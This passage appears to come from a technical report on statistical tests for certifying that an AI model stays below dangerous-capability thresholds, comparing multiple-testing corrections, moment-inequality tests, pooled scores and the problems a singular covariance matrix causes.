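The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With three capabilities and a total of 5%, each test has a level of 1.67%. Three successes in 40 have a p-value of 2.8%, so the cut-off falls from 3 to 2, where the chance of error is 0.8%.

With the correction, a model passes each test only if it solves at most 2 of 40 items. A model with a true solve rate of 5% has a 68% chance of doing so. If results are independent, its chance of passing all three tests is 31%, compared with 64% without the correction. The correction lowers the highest possible false-pass rate from 2.8% to 0.8%, but the evaluator had agreed to accept 5%, so the developer loses about half of its passes for protection the evaluator did not require.

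The correction lowers the chance of passing more as the number of thresholds grows. With ten capabilities, the corrected level is 0.5% and the cut-off falls to 1, so the same model would pass about 0.01% of the time, compared with 23% under the uncorrected test. In Zhang and colleagues' 32-slice simulation, dividing the level by 32 cut the exact test's rate of harmful releases from 2.6% to 0.05%, far below the 5% allowed.

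Even without the correction, 23% is low for a model at a quarter of the threshold. Saikali and Berger say tests built this way often have poor power, and they construct more powerful alternatives for some problems.

### When a correction is necessary

The uncorrected test supports one statement, that the model is below every threshold, and the developer may make it only if the model passes every test. A developer whose model fails the cyber test may still want to announce that it is below the biology and autonomy thresholds. This changes the procedure, because the developer now makes a separate claim for each test the model passes, regardless of the other results, and each claim is another chance for error.

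Suppose a model is at 20% on all three capabilities and the test results are independent. The chance that at least one uncorrected test falsely clears it, called the family-wise error rate, is 8.3%, which is above 5%. Bonferroni cut-offs reduce it to 2.4%. A false joint certificate requires all three tests to clear the model, which happens only 0.0023% of the time without any correction.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests of whether a model's success rate is below a safety threshold, and give Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities. The Bonferroni correction is right for separate claims about each capability, but it needlessly rejects safe models when used for a single joint certificate.

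For separate claims, Holm's procedure is a better correction than Bonferroni. *Multiple testing* (2026) recommends it as a uniform improvement and describes Bonferroni as especially conservative when p-values have strong positive dependence. Holm's procedure compares the smallest of three p-values with 1.67%, the next with 2.5% and the largest with 5%, and stops at the first that is too large. For the model with counts of 3, 0 and 2, it supports all three claims, whereas Bonferroni does not support the cyber claim. If the true rate is 5% everywhere and the results are independent, the chance of establishing all three claims is 56% with Holm's procedure, compared with 64% without correction and 31% with Bonferroni. If the model had solved 4 cyber items, the joint certificate would have failed, but Holm's procedure would still have supported the claims about biology and autonomy.

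Simes's test orders the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and rejects if, for any $k$, the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$. Xianyang Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, explains that the test's null hypothesis is that all the component null hypotheses are true. For a certificate, this means that the model is at or above every threshold, so rejection shows only that it is below at least one. If a model solved every cyber task and no biology tasks, the test would always reject this null hypothesis because the biology p-value would be tiny. Treating that rejection as a certificate would be a serious mistake. Simes's test can support claims about individual capabilities only with a further step, such as Hommel's procedure, which applies the test to every group of capabilities.

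An alarm is a more natural use, since its null hypothesis is that every capability is below its threshold. The Bonferroni-corrected alarm goes off at 15 successes on any one capability, so it misses a model with 14 on each of the three. A Simes alarm also goes off at 14 successes on any two capabilities, or at 13 on all three, so it would catch this model.

Unlike the intersection-union test, Simes's test relies on how the results are related to control the error rate. It does so when the p-values are independent and under several forms of positive dependence. It is not known whether it does so for every covariance matrix in two-sided tests on normally distributed data. Zhang proved that it does for any fixed number of tests if the level is small enough, and gave a computer-assisted proof for three tests at the 5% level. Those proofs do not cover the alarms here, which are one-sided and use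 binomial counts, but Simes's test would still control the error rate if the item sets were independent.

Publishing confidence bounds for every capability also requires a correction if readers are to trust all of them together. Three independent bounds that each hold 95% of the time may all hold only 86% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses the term "family-wise coverage" for the proportion of repeated experiments in which every interval contains its true value. In its tests with small samples, an elaborate resampling correction called max-T did no better than the simple Šidák correction, which for three intervals is almost identical to Bonferroni.

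Holm's procedure is less useful here. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues that Bonferroni gives honest simultaneous intervals for every metric, which the Holm and Hommel procedures cannot match. For the model with counts of 3, 0 and 2, the upper bound on the cyber rate is 18.3% without the correction and 21.6% with it. The model is certified at the 5% level even though its corrected cyber bound is above the 20% threshold. These results are consistent because the corrected bounds come with a stronger guarantee, that all three hold at once. A developer that publishes both results should say which guarantee applies to each.

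## Do fixed critical values still work when the inequalities are combined into one statistic?

An intersection-union test compares each capability with its own cut-off and never adds the results together. A single combined score may seem more efficient because it uses all 120 items at once, and econometricians have developed many tests that combine several inequalities into one statistic. In most of these tests, the null hypothesis is that every inequality holds, which makes the critical value harder to set and changes what a pass means.

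### Tests whose null is that every inequality holds

Economic theories often imply inequalities. Chen and Szroeter (2012), in *Testing Multiple Inequality Hypotheses*, give the example of production that depends on capital and labour. Adding either input should not reduce output, and doubling both should at most double it, so there are three inequalities to test together. Inequalities also arise when data are incomplete. Canay and Shaikh (2016), in *Practical and Theoretical Advances in Inference for Partially Identified Models*, consider an average of values between 0 and 1, some of which are missing. The true average must lie between what it would be if every missing value were 0 and what it would be if every missing value were 1. Researchers test candidate averages against both limits and keep those that are not rejected.

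Chen and Szroeter write the null hypothesis as $\mu_j \ge 0$ for every $j$, and the alternative as $\mu_j < 0$ for at least one. For dangerous capabilities we can set

$$\mu_j = c_j - p_j,$$

the margin by which the model's true success rate is below the threshold. Their null is then the intersection null, apart from a model exactly at a threshold, which they count as satisfying the inequality. An inequality binds if its margin is exactly zero, and it is slack if the margin is positive.

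The critical value is hard to set because it depends on which inequalities bind. Suppose the test statistic is the largest excess over any of three thresholds, measured in standard errors, and the estimates are independent and normal. If the model is at one threshold and far below the other two, a cut-off of 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it is at all three, the cut-off has to be 2.12 to give the same 5% chance, because there are three chances of a large excess. Using 1.645 for every model would give a 14% chance of a false alarm for a model at all three thresholds. If the cut-off were always 2.12, that chance would be only 1.7% for a model at one threshold and far below the others, but the test would miss more dangerous models.

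Collecting more data does not settle which case applies. Canay and Shaikh explain that the distribution of the statistic depends on the margin in standard errors, which is proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,\mu_j$. The error in the estimate of $\mu_j$ shrinks as $n$ grows, but multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$ scales it back up, so the evaluator never learns whether a model is exactly at a threshold or one standard error below it.

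### Two ways to set the critical value

The older solution is to set the cut-off for the least favourable case, which for these tests is a model exactly at every threshold. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) explains why this works for the largest-excess statistic. If the null is true, the observed excess on each capability is at most the estimation error, and equals it only when the inequality binds. A cut-off high enough for the largest of these errors is therefore high enough for every safe model.

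Finding the exact cut-off usually takes a simulation based on the estimated covariance matrix, but a slightly higher cut-off can be set without any data. *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (2017) tests four inequalities and uses the Bonferroni cut-off $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/4)$, which is 2.24 at the 5% level. This cut-off keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ in large samples, whichever inequalities bind.

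The drawback is low power. According to *A Random Attention Model* (2017), the loss may be severe, particularly when one or two inequalities fail and the rest are far from binding. An AI model that is dangerous in only one domain fits this pattern. If a model is two standard errors above the cyber threshold and has no ability in biology or autonomy, the test would flag it 64% of the time with a cut-off of 1.645 but only 45% of the time with 2.12.

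Canay and Shaikh partly defend the conservative approach. With normal data and a known covariance matrix, no other valid test is at least as powerful as the standard least favourable tests against every violation and more powerful against some. They still prefer tests that use the data to estimate which inequalities are slack, since these can be much more powerful against many violations and only slightly less powerful against others.

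Andrews and Soares (2010), in *Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities Using Generalized Moment Selection*, developed the best-known method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Divide each estimated margin by its standard error.
2. If the result is above a tuning value $\kappa_n$, treat the inequality as slack and leave it out when computing the critical value.
3. Treat all the other inequalities as binding.
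4. Simulate the statistic under those assumptions and take its 95th percentile as the cut-off.

The tuning value must grow with the number of observations, but more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. A common choice is $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 1.92 for 40 items. In the running example, with standard errors computed at the threshold, the method leaves out any capability on which the model solves 3 items or fewer. If it left out biology and autonomy, the cut-off for the largest excess would fall from 2.12 to 1.645.

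In large samples, this selection can only err by making the test more conservative. A binding inequality is very unlikely to look slack by more than $\kappa_n$ standard errors, because $\kappa_n$ grows with the sample size. The selection may keep a slack inequality that is close to its limit, but this only raises the cut-off. Andrews and Soares proved that the false-alarm rate is uniformly correct.

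To check whether a guarantee is uniform, we find the worst case at each sample size before letting the sample grow. A guarantee that holds for each model separately as the sample grows can still fail at every sample size for some model. Canay and Shaikh illustrate this with an unknown quantity that lies between two limits, each estimated with noise. An analyst extends each estimated limit outwards by 1.645 standard errors. For any fixed gap between the limits, the resulting interval contains the quantity at least 95% of the time in large enough samples. But at any sample size, a small enough gap reduces that rate to about 90%.

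However, the theory does not determine $\kappa_n$ for a particular sample. Shi (2025), in *Inference in Models Defined by Infinitely Many Inequalities*, notes that the choice can somewhat affect both the false-alarm rate and the power. Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2014), in *A Practical Two-Step Method for Testing Moment Inequalities*, avoid the problem by using part of the permitted error for the selection. They compute joint confidence limits for all the margins, with, say, a 0.5% chance of error, and use the least favourable margins inside those limits. They then test at 4.5%, so the two errors add up to 5%. According to Shi, how the error is divided affects only the power. The method also remains practical with hundreds of inequalities, whereas a competing method by Donald Andrews and Panle Barwick is limited to ten.

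With these newer methods, the evaluator cannot set the critical value before seeing the results. Chen and Szroeter's test also adapts to the data, but it does so within the statistic, so the critical value stays fixed.

### Chen and Szroeter's smoothed test

Their starting point is the sum of negative parts,

$$\sum_j \left[-\sqrt{T}\,\min(\hat\mu_j, 0)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of observations and $\hat\mu_j = c_j - \hat p_j$ is the estimated margin. Each capability whose observed rate is above its threshold adds its excess, and the others add nothing. To keep the formulas short, we can scale each margin so that $\sqrt{T}\hat\mu_j$ has a standard deviation of 1, which makes it the margin in standard errors.

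This sum does not have a normal distribution, even if the estimates do. The cause is the kink at zero, where $\min(x,0)$ changes abruptly from $x$ to 0. At a binding inequality the estimate falls on either side of the kink about equally often, however large the sample. Chen and Szroeter therefore replace the abrupt change with a weight $\Psi(K(T)x)$, so that each capability contributes

$$\sqrt{T}\,\Psi(K(T)\hat\mu_j)\,\hat\mu_j.$$

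The smoother $\Psi$ is a function that never increases and takes values between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for a large excess, and at zero it is positive and has no jump or kink. They try three smoothers: a step function that equals 1 up to $x=1$ and 0 beyond it, the logistic function $1/(1+e^x)$, and the normal tail probability $1-\Phi(x)$. The step function jumps at 1, away from zero, where a jump would cause problems.

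The multiplier $K(T)$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the margin grows. It has to satisfy two conditions:

$$K(T)\to\infty \quad\text{and}\quad K(T)/\sqrt{T}\to 0.$$

Any fixed positive margin eventually gets a weight near zero and drops out of the statistic, because $K(T)$ tends to infinity. A further condition requires the weight to vanish faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, so that the whole term disappears. A binding inequality stays in the statistic because $K(T)$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Its estimate is typically within a few multiples of $1/\sqrt{T}$ of zero, so $K(T)\hat\mu_j$ tends to zero and the weight tends to the constant $\Psi(0)$. The term is then approximately $\Psi(0)\sqrt{T}\hat\mu_j$, a constant times a normal variable. Chen and Szroeter recommend $K(T)=\sqrt{T/\log T}$. With the step function, this keeps a capability if its estimated margin is at most $\sqrt{\log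 T}$ standard errors, which is the selection rule above.

In finite samples the weighting introduces a small bias. At a binding inequality it trims large positive margins more than large negative ones, so the average contribution is slightly below zero, and an uncorrected test would raise too many false alarms. Chen and Szroeter subtract an adjustment term $\Lambda_j$ that approximates this average. For the step function it is

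$$\Lambda_j = -\phi\!\left(\sqrt{T}/K(T)\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With the recommended $K(T)$ this equals $-0.063$ for 40 observations and $-0.025$ for 250, and it tends to zero as the sample grows.

The test then divides the adjusted sum by its estimated standard deviation:

$$Q_1=\sum_j\left[\sqrt{T}\,\Psi(K(T)\hat\mu_j)\hat\mu_j-\Lambda_j\right],\qquad Q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\right).$$

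Here $Q_2$ is the square root of the weighted sum of the estimated variances and covariances. If every weight is zero, then $Q_2=0$ and the rule sets $Q=1$. The evaluator rejects the null, and so raises an alarm, if $Q<0.05$. This amounts to checking whether $Q_1/Q_2$ is below $-1.645$, regardless of how many capabilities there are or how many of them bind.

Their first theorem shows why one cut-off is enough. If every inequality holds and at least one holds with equality, $Q_1/Q_2$ tends to a standard normal variable, so in the limit $Q$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and is below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. If every inequality holds strictly, $Q$ tends to 1 and the chance of a false alarm tends to zero.

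Their second theorem makes the guarantee uniform. For any level $\alpha$ below one half,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\sup_{\text{null}}\;P(Q<\alpha)=\alpha,$$

where the supremum covers every data distribution that satisfies the null and some regularity conditions. These bound the variances and allow many cases in which the covariance matrix is singular. The proof separates the inequalities that nearly bind from the rest. The former behave like a normal sum, for which $-1.645$ is the right cut-off. The latter have clearly positive margins, so any weight they keep raises $Q_1$ by more than enough to offset its effect on $Q_2$, and can only make an alarm less likely.

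The table applies the test to the running example, using the step function, 40 items per capability and standard errors computed at the threshold.

| Items solved (cyber, biology, autonomy) | Capabilities kept | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q$ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 2 | cyber | −1.39 | 1.00 | 8.2% | no |
| 13, 0, 2 | cyber | −1.79 | 1.00 | 3.7% | yes |
| 13, 5, 5 | all three | 0.58 | 1.73 | 63% | no |

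In the first two rows, the test ignores the capabilities on which the model is clearly weak, so it raises the alarm at 13 successes, as a test of cyber alone would. The Bonferroni test needs 15.

The third row is disturbing because the test does not flag this model, even though it is as capable in cyber as the model above it and more capable in biology and autonomy. Its biology and autonomy results are now close enough to their thresholds for the test to keep them. Because they are still below those thresholds, their positive margins cancel the excess in cyber. The original sum of negative parts avoids this cancellation because it counts a positive margin as zero.

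The choice of smoother also matters with so few items. With the logistic function, a biology score of zero still gets a weight of 16%, and the second row's $Q$ rises from 3.7% to 43%. The theorems are large-sample results, and 40 items are too few for such weights to become negligible.

### How the test performed in simulations

Chen and Szroeter simulated samples of 250 observations with 4, 6 and 10 inequalities, repeating each setting 10,000 times. They drew the data from normal, logistic and uniform distributions and compared their test with four other tests. The critical values for those four came from the Andrews and Soares selection method and 10,000 bootstrap resamples.

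With the recommended $K(T)$, the highest false-rejection rate ranged across settings from 4.9% to 5.6% for the step function and from 4.6% to 5.8% for the logistic function. The rival test based on the original sum of negative parts had rates of 5.1% to 5.8%. Another common choice of $K(T)$ gave higher rates, up to 6.6% for the smoothed test and 7.0% for the rivals. The fixed cut-off therefore controls false rejections about as well as cut-offs that take far more computing, but unlike an exact binomial test, neither keeps the rate strictly below 5%.

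The next table gives the average power for normal data under the recommended tuning. In the "joint" columns, the inequalities fail together in the pattern that most favours the smoothed test. In the "uneven" columns, the violations are mostly in half of the inequalities. The quasi-likelihood ratio measures the squared distance from the estimates to the nearest point that satisfies every inequality.

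| Test | Joint, 4 inequalities | Joint, 10 | Uneven, 4 | Uneven, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, step function | 77% | 90% | 78% | 91% |
| Smoothed, logistic | 75% | 89% | 81% | 93% |
| Original sum of negative parts | 73% | 86% | 81% | 91% |
| Quasi-likelihood ratio | 71% | 85% | 83% | 94% |
| Largest excess | 59% | 65% | 77% | 83% |

The smoothed test does best when the inequalities are violated together, but the quasi-likelihood ratio does better when the violations are uneven. None of these settings included the pattern of a specialist model, where one inequality is violated and all the others are far from their limits.

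A formula in the paper shows how the pattern of violations affects the result. Suppose $k$ capabilities are close to their thresholds, the results are independent, and $d_j$ is the true margin in standard errors, negative if the model is over the threshold. In large samples, the probability of an alarm tends to

$$\Phi\!\left(-1.645-\frac{\sum_j d_j}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

Adding the margins together helps when a model is over all three thresholds. If it is one standard error over each, the sum test flags it 53% of the time, compared with 34% for the largest-excess test with its cut-off of 2.12. But if the model is two standard errors over in cyber and one standard error below in the other two, the margins add up to zero and the sum test flags it only 5% of the time, compared with 45% for the largest-excess test.

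### What the guarantee means for a dangerous model

The uniform size theorem limits false alarms about safe models to 5%, but it does not give the same protection against certifying unsafe models if a developer treats the absence of an alarm as a certificate. By the first theorem, $Q$ is uniform for a model exactly at the cyber threshold and far below the other two, so it exceeds 0.05 and the model passes 95% of the time. A model just over the cyber threshold passes almost as often.

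With 40 items and the step function, a model that never solves a biology or autonomy item sets off the alarm only if it solves at least 13 cyber items. For such a model, the test gives the same results as the no-detected-harm rule applied to cyber alone. More than half the time, that rule passes a model whose true cyber success rate is 30%.

Chen and Szroeter also prove that the test is consistent, which means that with enough data it will almost certainly detect any fixed violation. A larger sample therefore narrows the range of dangerous models that usually pass. It doesn't reduce the highest false-pass rate, because at every sample size there are models over a threshold but close enough to it to pass nearly 95% of the time.

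The test's inventors designed it to find evidence against a set of inequalities, so none of this is a defect. The test could be useful for monitoring a released model, especially if a new prompting technique might raise several capabilities slightly at once.

### Reversing the null with the smallest margin

Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, test whether a set of inequalities holds between two income distributions. One distribution dominates another if, at every income level, the share of people below that level is no higher, so poverty is no greater wherever the poverty line is drawn. Most earlier tests took dominance as the null. Davidson and Duclos point out that such tests can reject dominance but never establish it, so they take non-dominance as the null.

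They compute a $t$ statistic for the gap between the two distributions at each income level and use the smallest one. An evaluator can do the same with capabilities by dividing each estimated margin by its standard error and passing the model only if

$$\min_j \frac{c_j-\hat p_j}{\text{s.e.}_j} \ge 1.645.$$

The smallest value reaches 1.645 only if every value does, so this is an intersection-union test. It is also a combined statistic with a fixed critical value, and it is free of the problem of finding out which inequalities bind. Davidson and Duclos show that a false conclusion of dominance is most likely when the two distributions touch at exactly one point, and that in large samples the statistic has the same distribution whichever point that is. For capabilities, the corresponding case is the specialist at a single threshold. (With 40 items, exact binomial p-values should replace the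 normal approximation.)

Two continuous income distributions always meet at the extremes, where the share of people below a given income is 0 or 1 for both, and there are few observations nearby. Davidson and Duclos find that no sample can establish dominance over the whole range, so they test it over a restricted range of incomes. A similar limit applied to the 20% threshold, where 10 items were too few to certify any model.

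### Why other combined statistics fail

If a developer reverses the signs in one of the more powerful combined tests, so that $\mu_j = p_j - c_j$, the null becomes that the model is at or above every threshold. As with Simes's test, rejecting this null shows only that the model is below at least one threshold, so the test cannot certify that it is below all of them.

Another idea is to keep the sum of negative parts and pass a model only if the sum is very small. The sum is zero, its smallest possible value, whenever every observed rate is at or below its threshold. A model with a true cyber rate of 20% and no ability elsewhere solves 8 cyber items or fewer 59% of the time, so even the strictest possible cut-off would pass it that often. The quasi-likelihood ratio has the same flaw because it is also zero whenever the estimates satisfy all the inequalities. Both statistics measure only how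 far the estimates exceed the thresholds, so they cannot distinguish results just below the thresholds from results far below them.

A pooled score does make that distinction. Suppose the developer adds up the successes on all 120 items and tests whether the overall rate is below 20%. For a model at 20% on all three capabilities, the chance of 16 or fewer successes is 3.9%, and the chance of 17 or fewer is 6.5%. A model therefore passes the pooled test if it has 16 or fewer successes.

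| True rates (cyber, biology, autonomy) | Average rate | Pooled test passes | Intersection-union test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 3.9% | 0.0023% |
| 20%, 0%, 0% | 6.7% | 99.9% | 2.8% |
| 30%, 0%, 0% | 10% | 94% | 0.06% |
| 40%, 0%, 0% | 13.3% | 57% | under 0.001% |

The first row shows why pooling is attractive. A model that is safe on every capability almost always passes the pooled test, while it fails the intersection-union test more than a third of the time. But the pooled test also passes a specialist at the cyber threshold 99.9% of the time, and one at twice the threshold more than half the time. The pooled test does correctly control the chance of passing a model whose average rate is 20% or more. The specialists' averages are well below that, so the test is right to pass them on their average, but a pass doesn't show that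 their cyber capability is below its threshold.

Adding items would make this worse, because the pooled test would have stronger evidence that the specialist's average is low. In the 32-slice simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the harmful model's average rises by about 7.7 points despite its loss on one slice. With 512 examples per slice, that gain is more than 60 standard errors above the tolerated 2-point loss, so a test of the average would practically always release the model.

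A stricter cut-off would make the pooled test valid but less powerful than the intersection-union test. The specialist at the cyber threshold solves no biology or autonomy items, so its total is its cyber score, and the pooled cut-off must drop from 16 to 3 to keep its chance of passing below 5%. The resulting test is valid because a total of 3 or less implies that every score is 3 or less. Any model that passes it would therefore also pass the intersection-union test, which accepts 64 combinations of scores rather than 20. A model with a true rate of 5% on everything would pass the stricter pooled test 14% of the time and the intersection-union test 64% of the time.

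The same reasoning applies to any rule that lets a strong result offset a weak one. Suppose a rule never penalises a lower score and would pass a model with 4 cyber successes if its other results were good enough. A model with no ability in biology or autonomy always scores zero on both, which is the best possible result. If its true cyber rate is 20%, it solves 4 or fewer cyber items 7.6% of the time and passes every time this happens, so the rule's false-pass rate is above 5%. Giving cyber more weight in the total does not fix this unless the weight is large enough to prevent any offsetting.

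Combining p-values does not avoid the problem either. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling evidence from separate tests, multiplies their p-values. With three tests at the 5% level, it rejects if the product is at most 0.0018. A biology score of zero has a p-value of 0.00013, so the product is below 0.0018 whatever the other two p-values are. A model that solved every cyber task and every autonomy task but nothing in biology would therefore pass.

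Pooling is sound within a single capability when the threshold applies to the pooled rate. If the cyber set has 20 cryptography challenges and 20 web-security challenges, and the threshold is a 20% success rate on an equal mix of the two, the evaluator should add the scores. But the total may not reveal that a model is excellent at cryptography and useless at web security. If such a model would be dangerous, cryptography needs its own threshold and test.

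## What happens when the estimated covariance is singular or nearly singular?

Chen and Szroeter's test and the quasi-likelihood ratio both use an estimate of the covariance matrix. The quasi-likelihood ratio also needs its inverse, which a singular matrix does not have. A nearly singular matrix has an inverse, but small errors in the matrix can cause large errors in the inverse. The intersection-union test does not use the matrix, but it can still go wrong if the evaluator estimates each score's standard error from the data, because that estimate can be zero.

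### Where singularity comes from

If every item in a set has the same outcome, the estimated variance for that capability is zero, and the covariance matrix has a row of zeros, which makes it singular. With dangerous capabilities, this usually happens because the model solved nothing. The true success rate, and therefore the true variance, may be zero, but more often the rate is low and the model happened to fail every item. A model with a true rate of 5% fails all 40 items 13% of the time. If its rate is 5% on all three capabilities and the results are independent, at least one estimated variance is zero in 34% of evaluations. At a true rate of 1%, this rises to 96%, so a singular matrix is most likely for the models that most clearly should be certified.

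Shared items can also make the covariance matrix singular. If cyber and autonomy use the same 40 items, graded in the same way, the two scores are identical in every sample and their true correlation is 1. Too few items can make the estimated matrix singular even when the true one is not. If graders score the same 10 transcripts for 12 capabilities, the transcripts' deviations from their average sum to zero, so the estimated 12-by-12 matrix has rank at most nine and must be singular. Neither problem arises in the running example, where the item sets are separate and the evaluator can set the covariances to zero.

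Finally, one score may be an exact sum of others, as when a developer reports a cryptography score, a web-security score and their total. The total adds no information, so the covariance matrix is singular in the population and in every sample, however many items there are.

An evaluator can rely on an exact relationship between scores if it follows from how the scores are built, but not if it appears by chance. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction for updated models. Comparing the existing model's outputs with themselves gives a difference of zero by definition. If an updated model agrees with the existing one on every test example, the observed difference and its variance are also zero, but the updated model may still be worse.

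One of their experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, had about 36 test examples per digit and tolerated a loss of 3 percentage points. Suppose an update fails on 3% of examples that the old model gets right, and gains nothing elsewhere. A third of the time, the updated model would agree with the old one on all 36 examples, making the estimated variance zero. Their test did not use the estimated variance, but its margin of error was 41 points, and it rejected every proposed update. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 6,658 examples per digit.

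The effect of each source depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | No items solved | Shared or too few items | One score is a sum of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exact tests | valid | valid | valid |
| Separate plug-in normal tests | pass the model, however few the items | no added error | no added error |
| Statistics that invert the matrix | undefined | undefined or unstable | undefined |
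| Chen and Szroeter's test | ignores the capability | valid in large samples, with the right covariance | valid in large samples, unless errors cancel |

### When a model solves none of the items

With 40 items and a 20% threshold, the plug-in normal test underestimates the standard error at 4 successes, which raises its false-pass rate to 7.6%.

The error is much larger with 10 items and a 10% threshold. If the model solves none of them, then

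$$\hat p = 0,\qquad \text{s.e.}=\sqrt{\frac{0\times 1}{10}}=0,\qquad \hat p+1.645\,\text{s.e.}=0\le 0.10,$$

and the model passes. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% fails all 10 items with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A single success makes the observed rate equal to the threshold, and the model fails. The false-pass rate is therefore 35%, seven times the nominal level. The exact test treats that 35% as the p-value for zero successes, so it cannot pass any model on 10 items.

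| Items | Threshold | Plug-in test passes at | False-pass rate | Exact test passes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 4 or fewer | 7.6% | 3 or fewer |
| 10 | 20% | 0 | 11% | never |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 35% | never |
| 40 | 5% | 0 | 13% | never |
| 40 | 1% | 0 | 67% | never |

When only a score of zero passes, the false-pass rate is $(1-c)^n$, which grows as the developer uses fewer items. With a single item, a model that can solve half of all tasks passes half the time. Although the plug-in test has the form of a certificate, here a developer benefits from testing less, just as under the no-detected-harm rule.

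An intersection-union test built from these components has the same problem. Suppose there are three capabilities, each tested with 10 items against a threshold of 10%. A model with a true success rate of 10% in cyber and zero in the other two is certified 35% of the time. A model at 10% on all three is certified only 4.2% of the time if the results are independent. A developer who simulated only the model at all three thresholds would wrongly conclude that the test met the 5% level.

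This happens with real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues computed plug-in intervals for language models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark. Some had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which measures how often a system releases wrong outputs from a small language model, notes that the plug-in interval would have zero width if no false release occurred.

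More elaborate standard errors don't help when the model fails every question, because they are also zero. The bootstrap resamples the observed results, and resampling 40 failures always gives 40 failures. Miller's adjustment for related questions adds up products of deviations from the average score, and every deviation is zero if every score is zero.

Computing the standard error at the threshold helps. With 10 items and a 10% threshold, the standard error is 9.5 points, so a score of zero is only 1.05 standard errors below the threshold and the model fails. But this method is still approximate. With 25 items, a score of zero is 1.67 standard errors below the threshold and the model passes, even though a model at the threshold scores zero 7.2% of the time.

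Some evaluations award partial credit, so the binomial distribution does not apply. *ProxyGuard* uses a bound for scores with a known range. For scores between 0 and 1 with average $\bar X$ and estimated variance $\hat V$, the upper bound is

$$\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The last term does not depend on the estimated variance, so the margin stays positive even when that estimate is zero. If all 40 scores are zero and $\delta$ is 5%, the upper bound is 22%, which is too high to certify the model below a 20% threshold. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives 19%. The exact binomial bound is 7.2%, so evaluators have good reason to use it when items are scored yes or no.

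Any rule for dividing by a zero standard error has to suit the claim being tested. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026) test economic models of how people choose from menus. When they test whether a set of inequalities holds, they treat a non-zero difference divided by a zero standard error as plus or minus infinity. Under the same rule, a score of zero in a capability alarm would count as overwhelming evidence of safety. This does little harm, because a score of zero would give the evaluator no reason to raise an alarm about that capability.

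They are more cautious when they compute a confidence bound. If any standard error they need is zero, they set the lower bound to zero, which is uninformative. The equivalent for a certificate would be an upper bound of 100%, which would prevent false passes caused by zero variance but would also fail every model that solved nothing. The exact test avoids both problems because it accounts for how many items the model failed.

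### When capabilities share items

If all 40 items count towards both cyber and autonomy, the two scores are perfectly correlated and the two exact tests always agree. A model with a true rate of 20% on those items and no ability in biology therefore passes 2.8% of the time, the same as for one test alone. However, the shared items must be a fair sample of both task populations, and hacking tasks may be a poor measure of autonomy in general.

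In a 32-slice simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the harmful model passed the exact test in 2.8% of trials when all the slices used the same random draws, compared with 2.9% when the slices were independent. In the simulation of a safe model, using the same draws made the 32 scores identical, so the covariance matrix was about as singular as it could be. The safe model then passed in 96% of trials, compared with 24% when the slices were independent.

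Sharing items does not raise the maximum false-pass rate of plug-in tests either, though it makes the maximum easier to reach. With 10 items per capability and thresholds of 10%, a model at 10% on every capability passes 35% of the time if the items are shared, compared with 4.2% if the sets are independent. But a model at 10% on one capability and 0% on the others already passes 35% of the time with independent sets.

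Statistics that invert the estimated covariance matrix do not work when scores are perfectly correlated. According to *Exact Testing of Many Moment Inequalities Against Multiple Violations* (2019), the quasi-likelihood ratio requires an invertible covariance estimate; the sum of squared excesses does not, but it ignores the covariances.

Near-singularity can be harder to notice because the software still returns a number. Suppose a model scores one standard error above each of two thresholds. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores, the quasi-likelihood ratio is $2/(1+\rho)$. At a correlation of −0.5, the ratio is 4, which is below the 5% cut-off of a little under 5, so the test does not raise an alarm. If the evaluator has only 10 shared items and estimates the correlation as −0.8, the cut-off is still a little under 5 but the ratio is 10, so the test raises an alarm. Negative correlations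 like these can arise when a grader puts each attempt into one of several exclusive categories, because more attempts in one category leave fewer for the others.

*Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* notes that when there are more inequalities than observations, no method can estimate the covariance matrix consistently without an assumption about its structure, such as that most covariances are zero. The paper therefore focuses on the largest excess. It acknowledges that a statistic that inverts the matrix may be more powerful when there are few inequalities and plenty of data, because it accounts for correlations. *Exact Testing of Many Moment Inequalities* instead searches for the non-negative weighting of the inequalities that gives the strongest evidence of a violation. In simulations with 30 observations and 1,000 inequalities, this test performed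 well when only 10 inequalities were violated. Like the other combined tests, it looks for violations and does not certify their absence.

Chen and Szroeter's test uses the covariances but doesn't require inverting the covariance matrix. If cyber and autonomy share all 40 items and the model solves nothing in biology, the test with a step-function smoother raises the alarm at 13 successes, just as it would for cyber alone. If the evaluator wrongly treats the two scores as independent, the test counts the same evidence twice and raises the alarm at 12. The false-alarm rate for a model at both thresholds rises from 4.3% to 8.8% as a result.

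### When one score is the sum of others

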